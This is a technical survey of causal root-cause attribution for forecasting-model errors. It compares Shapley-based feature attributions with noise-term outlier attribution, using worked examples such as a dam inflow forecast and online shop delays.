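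*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4C + 40Y plus noise, where C is the carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes. Breakfast is independent of diabetes. But in this example, a glucose reading of 140 implies a 93% probability of diabetes if C is 60 and only 2% if C is 100, because the larger breakfast accounts for the reading. Ordinary Shapley values computed from conditional expectations therefore make a big breakfast look protective. Breakfast and diabetes both have arrows into glucose, which makes glucose a collider, and conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes.

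Their remedy is to observe the feature under study but set the others by intervention. The contribution of feature j in the context S becomes

E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

and the Shapley weights average it over all contexts. If somebody sets the glucose level artificially, it carries no information about diabetes, and neither does breakfast, whose score is zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including the extra accuracy gained by allowing for breakfast. The price is that the scores need not add up to anything.

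Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and compared one feature's weight on its own with its weight in the context of a second feature. They inferred the graphs with a discovery algorithm suited to such data instead of supplying them. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's weight a lot, while setting it left the weight almost unchanged. In a protein dataset with a known graph, high values of the protein PKC had mixed or negative ordinary scores, although PKC on its own was slightly positively associated with the target, whereas the new scores stayed slightly positive. Both tests use a feature's importance on its own as the standard, which Martin and Haufe themselves consider insufficient in general.

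They also object that causal Shapley values give breakfast a negative score. The score misrepresents breakfast's effect on diabetes, but it describes the model correctly, because entering a larger breakfast at a given glucose reading lowers the predicted probability. Somebody investigating the model's errors would want to know that.

### Learning the graph from data

The method in *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the graph from data, so the user doesn't have to supply one. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables and removes a connection when a statistical test indicates that the pair is independent given some of the other variables. The algorithm then gives a direction to as many of the remaining connections as the pattern of independences allows. A second algorithm estimates the strength of the causal effects. Causal SHAP multiplies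 each feature's causal Shapley value by that feature's share of the estimated effects on the outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

In a synthetic test by Ng and colleagues, smoking and stress cause both lung cancer and coffee drinking, and coffee has no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, compared with 1.95 from a common version of SHAP. The reference scores also came from SHAP, applied to a model without coffee. The reported error against them was 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 1.6357 for the next best method. Ng and colleagues label these figures root-mean-square errors, but the numbers in their table show that they are sums of squared differences for smoking and stress only. The methods rank the same either way.

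On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients with a disease from those without. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and the next-best method scored 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.015 and 0.025, so these differences are not evidence that Causal SHAP performs better.

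Causal SHAP is also risky for finding errors. A feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. If a model uses coffee as a stand-in for smoking and coffee habits change, its predictions will get worse, but the score for coffee will still be zero. The method also assumes no hidden variables.

### What a variable received and what it added

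In an example chain A → B → C, each variable equals its cause plus its own noise, which is normally zero. One day A's noise is 10 and the other noise terms are zero, so all three variables equal 10. If A and B are the players and C is the outcome, do-Shapley gives v({A}) = v({B}) = v({A, B}) = 10, and each player gets 5. B gets half the credit for passing on a shock that arose at A. If the players are the noise terms instead, A's noise gets 10 and B's gets 0.

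Both answers are correct. Holding B at zero would have protected C, so B's value did matter, but a technician sent to repair B would find nothing wrong with it. Root-cause attribution is meant to direct the technician, so it credits each variable only with what arose at that variable.

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) illustrate this distinction with three trains, A, B and C, where B waits for A and C waits for B. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is the delay B adds to what it inherited from A. Blaming B for the whole delay assumes that B could have left without waiting for A.

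The intrinsic contributions are Shapley values whose players are the noise terms. A coalition's value is minus the uncertainty about the target, measured by variance or entropy, that remains when the coalition's noise terms are known. Nobody can set a noise term directly, but there is an equivalent intervention on its variable, which keeps the variable's dependence on its causes and replaces only its own noise with a fresh random draw. In the train example, B still waits for A, but its own additional delay is drawn again.

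The target can be a prediction error, such as the dam's error r = 0.5 U₁ − U₂ + U_Y. If the rain noise has a standard deviation of 20 and the soil-water noise 10, each contributes 100 to the variance of the error, and the inflow's noise contributes its own variance. These contributions describe errors in general. For a single night, Shapley values can divide the actual outcome among the same players, as in the last row of the table. The inflow equals 2U₁ + 2U₂ + U_Y, so the cloudburst added 80 and the baked ground subtracted 20.

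| Method | Quantity divided on the bad night | Rain | Soil water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Forecast, +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Conditional SHAP | Forecast, +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Asymmetric values, causes first | Forecast, +30 | +60 | −30 |
| Causal Shapley values | Forecast, +30 | +30 | 0 |
| do-Shapley values | Inflow, +60 | +60 | 0 |
| Noise terms as players | Inflow, +60 | +80 | −20 |

do-Shapley gives soil water 0 because it averages two opposite effects. The soil was wetter than on an average night, which raised the river by 20, but drier than such heavy rain should have left it, which lowered the river by 20. Only the shortfall arose in the soil.

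Among the methods that keep features as players, asymmetric values come closest to root-cause attribution. In the chain, they also give B nothing when A comes first. But a fixed order assigns the entire joint effect of two noise terms to the downstream variable. In the squared-error game for the bad night, rain would get 400 and soil 500, instead of 600 and 300.

Crediting noise requires more knowledge than crediting values, because the graph and the data distribution alone don't determine a variable's intrinsic contribution. Janzing and colleagues describe two sets of equations with the same graph and distribution, in which one variable's intrinsic contribution to another is half a bit in the first set and zero in the second. The contributions also depend on which variables the graph includes. If A is missing from the chain, its shock becomes part of B's noise, and B gets all the blame.

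## Drawing a causal graph that contains the model and its error

To divide a prediction error among noise terms, an investigator needs a graph that contains both the error and its causes. Budhathoki and colleagues assume that the variables under study include the root causes. If something else explains the outlier, the investigator has to add it and search again. The investigator therefore starts by listing the outcome, the model's inputs, any causes of either that are not among the inputs, the prediction and the error. At the dam, the causes missing from the inputs include the rain and a sluice upstream.

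The prediction depends only on the model's inputs, and the error only on the prediction and the outcome, so anyone who runs the model can draw these arrows with certainty, even without knowing anything about rivers. If the model's output is partly random, the prediction also needs a noise term. The arrows among rain, soil and inflow are claims about the world and may be wrong. The dam's graph is below, with M₂ for the soil-water reading and Ŷ for the prediction.

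| Arrows | Where they come from |
|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂, X₁ → Y, X₂ → Y | Hydrology |
| X₂ → M₂ | The soil sensor |
| M₂ → Ŷ | The model |
| Ŷ → r, Y → r | Subtraction |

Sometimes the graph also needs an arrow from the prediction to the outcome. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) starts from the observation that people act on sales forecasts. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 80, stocks 80 items and has customers for 100. It will record sales of 80 and an error of zero, even though the forecast was 20 below demand. The dam's graph would need the same arrow if operators upstream held back water whenever the forecast was high.

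### An error node without noise

The error r := Y − Ŷ needs no noise term, because Y and Ŷ determine it completely. The prediction's equation is Ŷ := f(M₂), and nobody has to estimate f, since the program can compute it for any input. In the documentation for DoWhy, a Python package for causal analysis, *Customizing Causal Mechanism Assignment* explains how to give a node a known function instead of fitting one.

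Yokoyama and colleagues instead draw a graph that contains the inputs, the outcome and the error, but not the prediction. They fit an equation for the error from data and give it its own noise term. This is reasonable when nobody can query the model, for example because only its logged forecasts survive. Otherwise it has a drawback, because the method can attribute part of the error to that noise term, which only measures how badly the fitted equation approximates the model.

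The imitation is also likely to be worst on the unusual cases that people want explained. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) bounds the error of a fitted equation at an anomalous input, and one term in the bound is the gap between the distribution of the training data and that of the anomaly. Yokoyama and colleagues also learned the dam's graph from the forecasting model's errors on its training data, where a flexible model's errors are usually smaller than on new data.

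The same issue arises with business metrics. Revenue is units sold times average price, and a decomposition based on this formula accounts for a change in revenue exactly, as Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*. Fitted causal models leave residual noise at each node, so the contributions computed from them typically don't add up to the change. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the exact formulas and adding the causal relations that the formulas leave out, such as an effect of price on units sold.

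Correlations involving nodes without noise can be misleading. Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*, recommend giving these nodes a double outline and warn of "tautological associations", which arise when someone compares a quantity with something computed from it. The error is computed from the inflow, so the two are correlated even if the model is perfect. On the nights with the highest inflows, the noise is positive more often than usual, so the forecasts are too low on average. An engineer who plots errors against inflows may conclude that the model handles floods badly. Plotting errors against forecasts avoids this problem.

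Berrie and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning a graph from data can't handle such nodes. It therefore seems safer to work out the river's part of the graph first, then attach the prediction and the error by hand.

### The water in the ground and the number in the program

The soil water and its reading need separate nodes because a sensor fault affects the forecast but not the river. If the sensor had stuck at 50 on the bad night, the forecast would have been 150 and the inflow still 120, an error of −30. A single node could not represent this, because any change in it would alter both the forecast and the inflow.

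*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) builds a method on the distinction between these two kinds of anomaly. Every variable has a true value and a recorded one. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value, whereas a mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value, and its effects can spread to downstream variables. Because faults are rare, the method favours explanations with few faults. If a recorded value fits neither its causes nor its effects, one bad reading is more plausible than two mechanisms failing at once.

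Suhr and colleagues tried the method on 5,000 taxi trips in New York. One trip was recorded as 9.4 miles long, but it lasted 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The method classified the distance as a measurement error. It classified two $52 fares for very short trips as mechanistic anomalies. These fares were recorded correctly, but they were the flat fare for rides to or from JFK airport, so the usual pricing rule did not apply.

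The method assumes that readings have no effects, and Suhr and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a reading feeds into a later mechanism, as it does when a forecasting model takes it as input. If nobody acts on the forecast, the investigator can avoid the problem by applying the method to the river's variables alone and then computing the prediction from the readings. The prediction adds no evidence about whether the readings are correct, because it is a known function of them.

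Another limitation is harder to avoid. If a variable has no measured effects, a faulty reading of it looks the same as a real change in it, however much data there is. The inflow is such a variable, since its only effect in the graph is the error, which the engineer computes from the flow meter's reading. These data therefore can't distinguish a broken flow meter from an open sluice. A measurement further downstream, such as the reservoir's level, could help tell them apart.

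### An extreme input need not cause an error

If the model receives both rain and soil water and has learned the river's equation perfectly, then f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂. On the bad night it forecasts 60 + 60 = 120, which equals the inflow, so the error is zero even though three times the usual rain fell.

The result is general. Let the outcome be Y := m(X) + U_Y, where X stands for the model's inputs. Assume that they include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects, that the readings are correct, and that U_Y averages zero and is independent of X. The expected outcome given the inputs is then m(X). If the model has learned it, so that f = m, the error is

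r = Y − f(X) = m(X) + U_Y − m(X) = U_Y.

The error doesn't contain the noise term of any input, so no input can be a root cause of it, however extreme its value. A large error from such a model can only come from the outcome's own mechanism.

To demonstrate their method, Yokoyama and colleagues add a shock of 20 to a variable X₁, which affects the outcome through X₂. They reason that the error was unusually large because X₁ was unusually large. In their equations, the outcome is 3.8 times the previous value of X₂, plus noise between 0 and 1. The shock raises X₂ by 76 and the outcome by about 289, but a model that received X₂ and had learned this equation would be wrong by at most 0.5. If the error is large, the model must also have not learned the true relationship. That would not be surprising, because X₁ can't exceed 5 without the shock. X₁ is therefore a root cause only because the model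 failed on values outside its training data.

The same result holds for average performance. Zhang and colleagues work through a case with one input, in which the true slope changes from θ₁ to θ₂ while the model's slope stays at c. A shift in the input's mean receives a share of the change in loss proportional to (θ₁ − c)² + (θ₂ − c)². This share is zero if the model's slope equals the true slope both before and after.

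It isn't enough for the model to make the best possible use of its inputs. The forecast 3X₂ does so if the river's noise terms are normally distributed, but its error still contains the rain's noise because rain isn't one of the model's inputs. The noise also has to be additive. If it multiplies the flow instead, the rain can enlarge an error that it didn't cause. Noise of 10% then produces an error of 6 on an average night and 12 on the night of the cloudburst.

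How much of a real model's error is noise of this kind? Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, study simulated series, for which they can compute the true expected outcome μ and the variance of the outcome around it. For a given history, the expected squared error is

variance of the outcome + (Ŷ − μ)².

On average, the second term is the sum of a part due to information the model lacks and a part due to imperfect learning. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues strengthened the links among four series, and the errors of six forecasting models grew. The second term accounted for only 0.7% to 3.9% of the increase, so a better model could have prevented very little of it. These percentages may not apply to rivers, because the simulated systems were linear and stronger links were bound to make them less predictable.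 The percentages also don't measure the second term's share of the total error.

### Four ways for a shock to become an error

In practice, extreme inputs often come with large errors because one of the assumptions fails. The table starts from the bad night, with rain at 60 and soil water at 30, and a model that had learned the river's behavior perfectly and made no error. Each row changes one thing.

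| Route | What is different | Forecast | Inflow | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The training data had no rain above 50, and the model treats 60 as 50 | 110 | 120 | +10 |
| Faulty reading | A blocked rain gauge reports 20 | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Omitted cause | The model doesn't receive the rain and predicts 3x₂ | 90 | 120 | +30 |
| Changed outcome mechanism | New drains make each unit of soil water add 2.5 to the inflow instead of 2 | 120 | 135 | +15 |

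The first row describes how models built from decision trees tend to behave. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) calls their inability to forecast beyond the range of the training data an important limitation. The Taisetsu Dam study used a forecasting model of this type.

Causal attribution would assign the error of 10 to the rain. By definition, the model can't be a root cause, because it applied the same function as on every other night. This is of little use to an engineer, who can retrain the model but can't change the weather. Idé and Abe write that a deviation may be due to a poorly trained model or to an unusual case, and this error required both. Engineers can test separately whether a better model would have predicted more accurately by running one on the same night's data. If they replaced the model last week, though, the prediction's mechanism has changed and can be a root cause.

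An attribution can find the rain because the graph includes it, even though the model does not. If a cause such as the sluice is missing from the graph too, the engineer learns only that something unusual happened to the inflow. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) describes what may be a real case. Neural networks trained to forecast rivers in southern Africa did poorly at capturing important influences on the flow, perhaps including transfers of water between basins, whose timing is unlikely to show up in rainfall records.

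With the new drains, the root cause is the inflow's own mechanism, but the size of the error depends on the soil. On an average night, with soil water at 20, the drains would add only 10. A Shapley calculation would therefore attribute part of the error to whatever made the ground wetter than usual.

### Choices that remain

Whoever draws the graph must choose how finely to split the variables, since almost any variable can be divided into parts or summed into a larger whole, as Berrie and colleagues observe. A coarse node hides detail. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a single node for a shop's conversion rate may show that the rate changed but not in which group of customers. Finer nodes need more arrows, and Zhou and colleagues count up to 2^(m(m−1)) possible arrangements of arrows for m variables, which is about a million for five variables. A sensible compromise is to separate things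 that different people would have to repair.

The Taisetsu model has 21 soil-water inputs, three for each of seven rainfall stations. A formula computes each station's three inputs from its rainfall record, so one faulty record can distort all three. A graph with only the soil-water values has no node for that fault, but adding the seven rainfall records would provide one.

The graph needs still more nodes to represent time, since rain an hour ago and rain now are different variables. Yokoyama and colleagues give each variable a node for every lag, then add up its shares. With 21 soil-water variables, the inflow and the error, the current step and five lags would make 138 nodes. Adding up the shares also hides when the problem began. To be able to use ordinary methods, they treat observations further apart than the longest lag as approximately independent. That is doubtful in their own example,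 where the longest lag is one step and X₁ keeps 80% of its previous value, so values of X₁ two steps apart still have a correlation of 0.64.

Time order rules out some arrows, because tonight's inflow can't affect this morning's rain. The order of alarms is less reliable. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) explains that a downstream sensor that reacts abruptly may trigger an alarm before the sensor at the root cause, even though the fault reached the downstream sensor later.

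Causal graphs usually represent an image or a text as a single node. Zhang and colleagues do this with microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, representing each image by a list of numbers from a pretrained neural network. An attribution can then show that the images changed, but not whether the scanner or the staining was responsible, unless the graph has separate nodes for these causes. Zhang and colleagues draw the arrow from image to label because pathologists assign the labels by looking at the images. If the outcome were the tumour itself, the arrow would point from the tumour to the image.

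Inputs that are effects of the outcome are common in medicine, where a disease causes the test results that a model uses to predict it. Because the inputs still cause the model's output, as Janzing and colleagues stress, the graph then has a path from the outcome through the input to the prediction, as well as the direct arrow from the outcome to the error. A perfect model no longer protects the inputs from blame. Suppose the engineer estimates the inflow from the reservoir level, L := Y + U_L, with everything measured as a deviation from its average. If Y and U_L are independent and have the same distribution, the best estimate is L/2, and the error is

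r = Y − (Y + U_L)/2 = (Y − U_L)/2.

A wind that pushes water against the gauge and raises its level by 20 lowers the error by 10.

People who know the system have to supply most of the uncertain arrows. Budhathoki and colleagues used a map for a group of English rivers, since water flows from the upstream stations to the one below the point where the rivers meet. For an online shop, they reversed the arrows in a diagram of which service calls which, because a slow database slows the website that calls it. Zhang and colleagues based their graph for intensive-care patients on one that earlier research had learned from data, an approach with its own difficulties. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* describes a looser alternative, in which a program ranks the possible causes using a description of the system in ordinary language, and nobody has to commit to a graph.

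Local knowledge can also supply the equations. In the English case, weather affects all the stations, so a regression of the downstream flow on the upstream flows would have given biased coefficients. Budhathoki and colleagues instead assumed that most of the water passing the upstream stations would reach the downstream one, so they set each coefficient to 1 and calculated the noise by subtraction.

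## Tracing one large error to its source

Once a graph has equations, an engineer can recover every noise term for a night with a large error. Several may look a little odd, so she still has to work out how much each contributed to the error. Budhathoki and colleagues do this by returning the noise terms to their usual behaviour one at a time and calculating how much less likely an error of that size becomes. They divide the improbability of the error among the terms, not its size, which explains some of the method's stranger results.

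### How improbable an error is

The analyst starts by choosing a function τ that defines "extreme". Setting τ(r) = r counts only forecasts that were too low, while using the distance of r from its average counts errors in both directions. The outlier score of an observed error r* is

S(r*) = −ln P{ τ(r) ≥ τ(r*) },

where P is the probability under ordinary conditions. If errors at least this extreme occur on one night in ten, the score is 2.30, and if they occur on one night in a thousand, it is 6.91. The function τ can also be the output of an existing outlier detector, which the formula converts to the same scale.

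Distance from the average in standard deviations is a more familiar measure, but it can mislead along a chain of causes. In the 2019 version of their paper, Budhathoki and colleagues take a variable Y that always equals X³. When X is extreme, Y can be many more standard deviations from its average than X is, so Y seems to be the root cause even though X fully determines it. Their outlier scores are the same, because the probability of a value at least as extreme is the same for both variables.

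An outlier is also unlikely to become much stronger as it spreads. If X has a score of at least c, the probability that Y has a score of at least c + d is at most e^(−d), which is below 1% for d = 5. Several ordinary events can coincide to produce a rare one, so Budhathoki and colleagues go too far when they conclude that only rare events can explain a rare event. For example, ten heads in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand, but their method would divide the score equally among the tosses, giving each an unremarkable 0.69.

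### Returning the noise terms to normal

The analyst uses data from ordinary operation to fit any equation she doesn't already know. For each variable, she keeps the leftover noise values as a record of how it usually behaves. She then computes the noise values for the case with the large error.

This works only if the equations are invertible, meaning that the values of a variable and its direct causes determine the noise. Equations with additive noise always are, since the noise is the variable's value minus the value predicted from its causes. An equation such as X₂ := max(X₁, N₂) is not invertible, because if X₁ and X₂ are both 60, N₂ could have been anything up to 60, and the analyst can't tell whether it was unusual. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (Oesterle, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) handles a problem of this kind by averaging over the noise values compatible with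 the observations.

The next step is to choose a set I of noise terms, draw new values for them from their usual distributions, and keep the remaining noise terms at their values from the bad case. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of P_I, the probability of an error at least as extreme as r*. If noise term j then joins the set, its contribution is

C(j | I) = ln [ P_I / P_{I ∪ {j}} ].

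A contribution of 2.30 means that the error was ten times as likely with j at its actual value as with j redrawn. The contribution depends on which terms are already in I, so the method averages it over all orders of redrawing. This average is a Shapley value.

The shares add up to the outlier score, S(r*). If we redraw nothing, the bad case repeats, so the probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If we redraw everything, we get ordinary cases, and the probability is the one in the definition of the score. Every order of redrawing therefore goes from 0 to S(r*), so the contributions along the way add up to S(r*).

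Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented online shop whose website was very slow for one customer. Delays were also high in the shop's database and in its shipping and buying services. The website gets 58% of the score, the database 40%, and the shipping and buying services 1% each, because their delays mostly came from other parts of the system.

### Weak outliers and negative shares

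The most extreme variable is not always the root cause. Let Y := X + N, where X and N are independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that X is 2 and N is 1, so that Y is 3. Budhathoki and colleagues use this example in the 2019 version. Y is the stronger outlier, at 2.1 of its own standard deviations above average, compared with 2 for X. But a noise value of 1 or more occurs in about one case in six, so Y's value is not unusual given X. With τ(Y) = Y, the redrawing method also attributes most of the score to X, which accounts for 3.01 of the total 4.08, while Y's own noise accounts for 1.07.

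Now suppose that X is 3 and N is −1, so that Y is 2 and its score is 2.54. X's share of the score is 4.49 and N's is −1.95. N's share is negative because N held Y down, and a more typical value of N would have made Y a stronger outlier. Negative shares make percentages awkward to read, since X accounts for 177% of the score here. But they can reveal that something unusual happened to be compensating for the fault.

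### Can anyone change the noise?

One objection is that nobody can carry out the intervention in this calculation, because an engineer can neither see nor set a noise term. Budhathoki and colleagues accept that intervening on noise is literally infeasible, but they point to the equivalent intervention used in the train example. Here, someone could set the soil water to the amount that its equation gives for the night's rain and a freshly drawn noise value.

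Once the noise value is fixed, an equation becomes a definite rule that turns causes into an effect. If a variable and its only cause can each be on or off, there are just four such rules: always on, always off, copy the cause, or reverse it. The noise value selects the rule that applied in this case. Redrawing the noise replaces that rule with one that normally applies, which is what we need to find out which mechanism behaved abnormally.

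This seems a good answer to the objection that the calculation is meaningless, but it doesn't make the calculation testable. The other noise terms have to keep their values from that night, which can't be repeated, so the intervention can happen only inside the fitted model, and any mistake in the equations carries over into the shares. A large share for the soil's noise also doesn't show whether the ground had baked hard or a pumping crew had been at work. Oesterle and colleagues call intervening on noise "highly non-trivial in practice", yet they also choose noise terms as their candidate causes. Their reason is that this leaves the connections among the observed variables intact, so the method can identify a variable that was abnormal given its causes, not just the one with the most abnormal value.

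### The same error under four methods

A small example makes it possible to compare this method with feature attribution exactly. N₁ is 5 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. N₂ is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The two are independent, and the equations are

X₁ := N₁

X₂ := 2 X₁ + N₂

Y := X₂.

The model receives X₁ and X₂ but doesn't use X₁; it predicts min(X₂, 6). It never predicts more than 6, perhaps because its training data contained no higher outcomes. Only four cases are possible.

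| N₁ | N₂ | Probability | Outcome | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.009 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the last case occurs. The probability of an error of at least 5 is 0.001, so the outlier score is −ln 0.001 = 6.91. The probability is 0.01 if we redraw only N₁ and 0.1 if we redraw only N₂. In either order, redrawing N₁ therefore divides the probability by 100 and redrawing N₂ divides it by 10. The attributions are ln 100 = 4.61 for X₁ and ln 10 = 2.30 for X₂.

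| Method | Quantity divided | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Prediction minus its average, 5.84 | 0 | 5.84 |
| Causal Shapley values | Prediction minus its average, 5.84 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| SHAP of the squared loss, outcome held at 11 | Loss minus its average, −92.96 | 0 | −92.96 |
| Noise terms as players | Outlier score, 6.91 | 4.61 | 2.30 |

Marginal SHAP assigns all of the attribution to X₂ because X₂ is the only input the program uses. This is the right answer for someone auditing the program. For example, it correctly implies that a faulty reading of X₁ could not have affected the prediction.

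Causal Shapley values depend on how the prediction responds when somebody sets the real variables. Setting X₁ to 5 pushes X₂ to at least 10 and the prediction to 6. Setting X₂ to 11 also pushes the prediction to 6. Either is enough by itself, so they share the credit equally. This correctly explains why the prediction was so high, but it doesn't explain the error, because the prediction was too low.

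The loss attribution compares the model's actual squared error, 25, with the average squared error it would have made with substitute values of X₂, 117.96. Using the actual value of X₂ greatly reduced the error. An engineer who saw only that X₂ was involved in the error and removed it from the model would make the forecasts much worse.

The noise-based attribution identifies the abnormal events that made such an error possible, and we can check its ranking against the equations. If N₁ had been 0, X₂ and the prediction would both have been 1, and there would have been no error. If N₂ had been 0, the error would still have been 4. An engineer who can investigate only one of the two variables should choose X₁. None of the four methods attributes any of the error to the model itself, even though a model without the cap would have made no error.

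### Rarity and size

X₂ gets a third of the score, although resetting its noise removes only a fifth of the error. This is because the method explains the event "an error of at least 5", so an error of 4 doesn't count. If the event were "an error of at least 4", the score would be 4.61 and all of it would go to X₁.

The shares can even reverse the ranking. If N₂ took the value 1 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, X₂ would get a share of 6.91 and X₁ would still get 4.61. X₂ would then rank first, even though resetting N₂ would still leave an error of 4.

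Budhathoki and colleagues discuss this behaviour in an appendix, using the example Y := αX + N, where X and N have the same distribution and happen to take the same positive value. X's share does not depend on α, although one might expect it to be larger when α is large. (Their algebra drops a factor; with it restored, the two shares are exactly equal.) They point out that we intuitively treat a slightly smaller outlier as the same event. Counting every value of at least (1 − ε) times the observed one would bring the method closer to this intuition, but they decide against it because someone would have to choose ε. They also argue that the problem fades as the number of variables grows, since most of the calculation is then done with other noise terms already redrawn, and their variation masks a weak contribution. For a graph with only a few variables, it seems wise to repeat the calculation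 with a lower threshold, such as 80% of the observed error. If a share disappears at that threshold, the event it was assigned to had little to do with the error's size.

Another option is to divide the size of the error directly. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) compares two observations of the same person or system. Its method switches the causes from their old values to their new ones one at a time, records how the output changes, and averages over all orders. An appendix applies this method to recovered noise values. In our example, if we compare with a night on which both noise terms were 0, N₁ gets 4.5 of the error and N₂ gets 0.5. These figures are probably more useful than the shares of the outlier score for someone who wants to reduce errors, but they depend on which reference case is chosen.

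This method can also attribute part of an error to the model, because a changed mechanism can be one of the players. Suppose somebody replaced an uncapped model with the present one last week. The old model would have made no error on the bad night, and the new one makes no error on an ordinary night. Only the combination produces the error of 5, so the new model and the night's events get 2.5 each.

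The paper's main case study covers 595 Americans, 585 of whom earned more in 1982 than in 1976. About 76% of the average rise came from a change in how the fitted model turned characteristics into earnings, and 24% came from changes in the characteristics themselves, mainly work experience. For the person with the largest rise, the method attributes most of the change to six more years of experience and ten more weeks of work. That explanation is hard to accept, because the logarithm of this person's earnings went from 6.2 to 8.3, which means the earnings grew about eightfold. The shares add up to the change in the fitted model's output, which can leave out much of an individual's actual change. Explaining a prediction error requires the version with noise terms, because the error is the part that the fitted model fails to predict.

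Budhathoki and colleagues mention two further oddities of this method. If a coefficient changes from +1 to −1 while the input also changes from +1 to −1, the output stays the same and both changes get a share of zero. The shares also don't add up over time, so twelve monthly attributions need not sum to the attribution for the year.

### When the method misses a fault

Budhathoki and colleagues tested their outlier method on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations. They set between one and five noise terms to values three to five standard deviations from average, and checked whether the method ranked the corresponding variables first. It did better than ranking variables by their own distance from average. Its advantage shrank as they deleted arrows from the graph, but even with 40% of the arrows missing it did no worse than the simple ranking. They warn against generalising from this,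 since there is no reason to trust the method if the equations have entirely the wrong form. They also rank the true causes in their benchmark by the size of their coefficients, although they explain in the appendix that the shares don't measure this.

They also applied the method to the English rivers, using 3,267 daily readings to learn what was normal. The method attributed four very high flows in March 2019 almost entirely to the upstream stations. This agrees with the readings but is unsurprising, because the upstream flows were at their peaks and the downstream station's noise was only what remained of its flow after subtracting theirs.

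Yokoyama and colleagues looked for conditions that make the attribution fail. Their full method first learns a graph from data, but for these tests they supplied the true graph. In their system, X₁ and X₃ influence X₂, which influences X₄, and every noise term is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They added a shock of between 0 and 10 to X₁ or X₂ in a single sample and counted a success when the shocked variable got the largest share of X₄'s outlier score. They repeated each setting 50 times.

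Detection generally succeeded when the shock was well above 0.5, the average of the ordinary noise, and became unreliable for smaller shocks. It was also less reliable when they shocked X₂ while strengthening the link from X₁ to X₂, they suggest because the influence of X₁ then outweighed the shock. In a second system with much weaker links, they could reliably detect only large shocks to X₁. With that system's original coefficients, a shock of 5 to X₁ changes X₄ by only 0.1, while X₄'s own noise can vary by as much as 1.

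Some of these failures are arguably correct answers. If a shock of 0.3 raises a noise value from 0.4 to 0.7, the new value is still ordinary, and no method given only this sample could identify it as a fault. If X₁ hardly affects X₄, then X₁ did not make X₄ unusual and should get little credit. The researchers chose the sample because it contained the shock, whether or not X₄ was extreme. They also changed one coefficient when they added the shock. This is itself a change of mechanism, but naming the variable with the changed coefficient counted as correct only if the shock was on that variable too. Still, a real fault that is small relative to everyday variation, or far from the target, can go undetected even with the right graph.

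The target in these tests was X₄, an ordinary variable, not the error of a forecasting model. Yokoyama and colleagues expect the same limits to apply to prediction errors and cite a later experiment as confirmation, but its target was also X₄. The limits may differ for prediction errors because a forecasting model can cancel a shock before it reaches the error. In the worked example, N₂ = 1 on its own raises both the outcome and the prediction by 1, so the error stays at 0. To judge whether a shock is detectable, an engineer needs to know how strongly it affects the error, which may differ from how strongly it affects the outcome.

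Very large shocks cause a different problem. An analyst who estimates probabilities by counting among 10,000 simulated cases can't get a finite outlier score above 9.21, because the smallest nonzero fraction she can count is one in 10,000. Yokoyama and colleagues add a shock of 20 in their demonstration, where ordinary noise never exceeds 1, so the true probability of such a value is zero and its outlier score is infinite. Any finite score a program reports then depends on the distribution it fitted or on how it handles a count of zero. If two noise terms are both far outside their usual range, there may be no sound basis for ranking them.

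### Cost, and alternatives to averaging over every order

Each set of noise terms to redraw requires its own simulation. Budhathoki and colleagues report that exact calculation takes minutes for up to tens of variables. For more variables, they sample orders of the noise terms, as is usual for large games, and each order requires only about as many probabilities as there are noise terms. Sampling is the only option for a graph with 138 nodes, like the dam's with all its time lags.

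Zhou and colleagues, who study changes in business metrics, object to averaging over orders at all. They argue that some orders are causally impossible and that each variable's contribution should follow the causal path, given what has already happened to its causes. This objection is weaker when the players are independent noise terms, because any of them could have taken a different value without the others changing. But Budhathoki and colleagues agree, in their paper on unit-level changes, that if the changes took place in a natural order, one can use that order instead of averaging.

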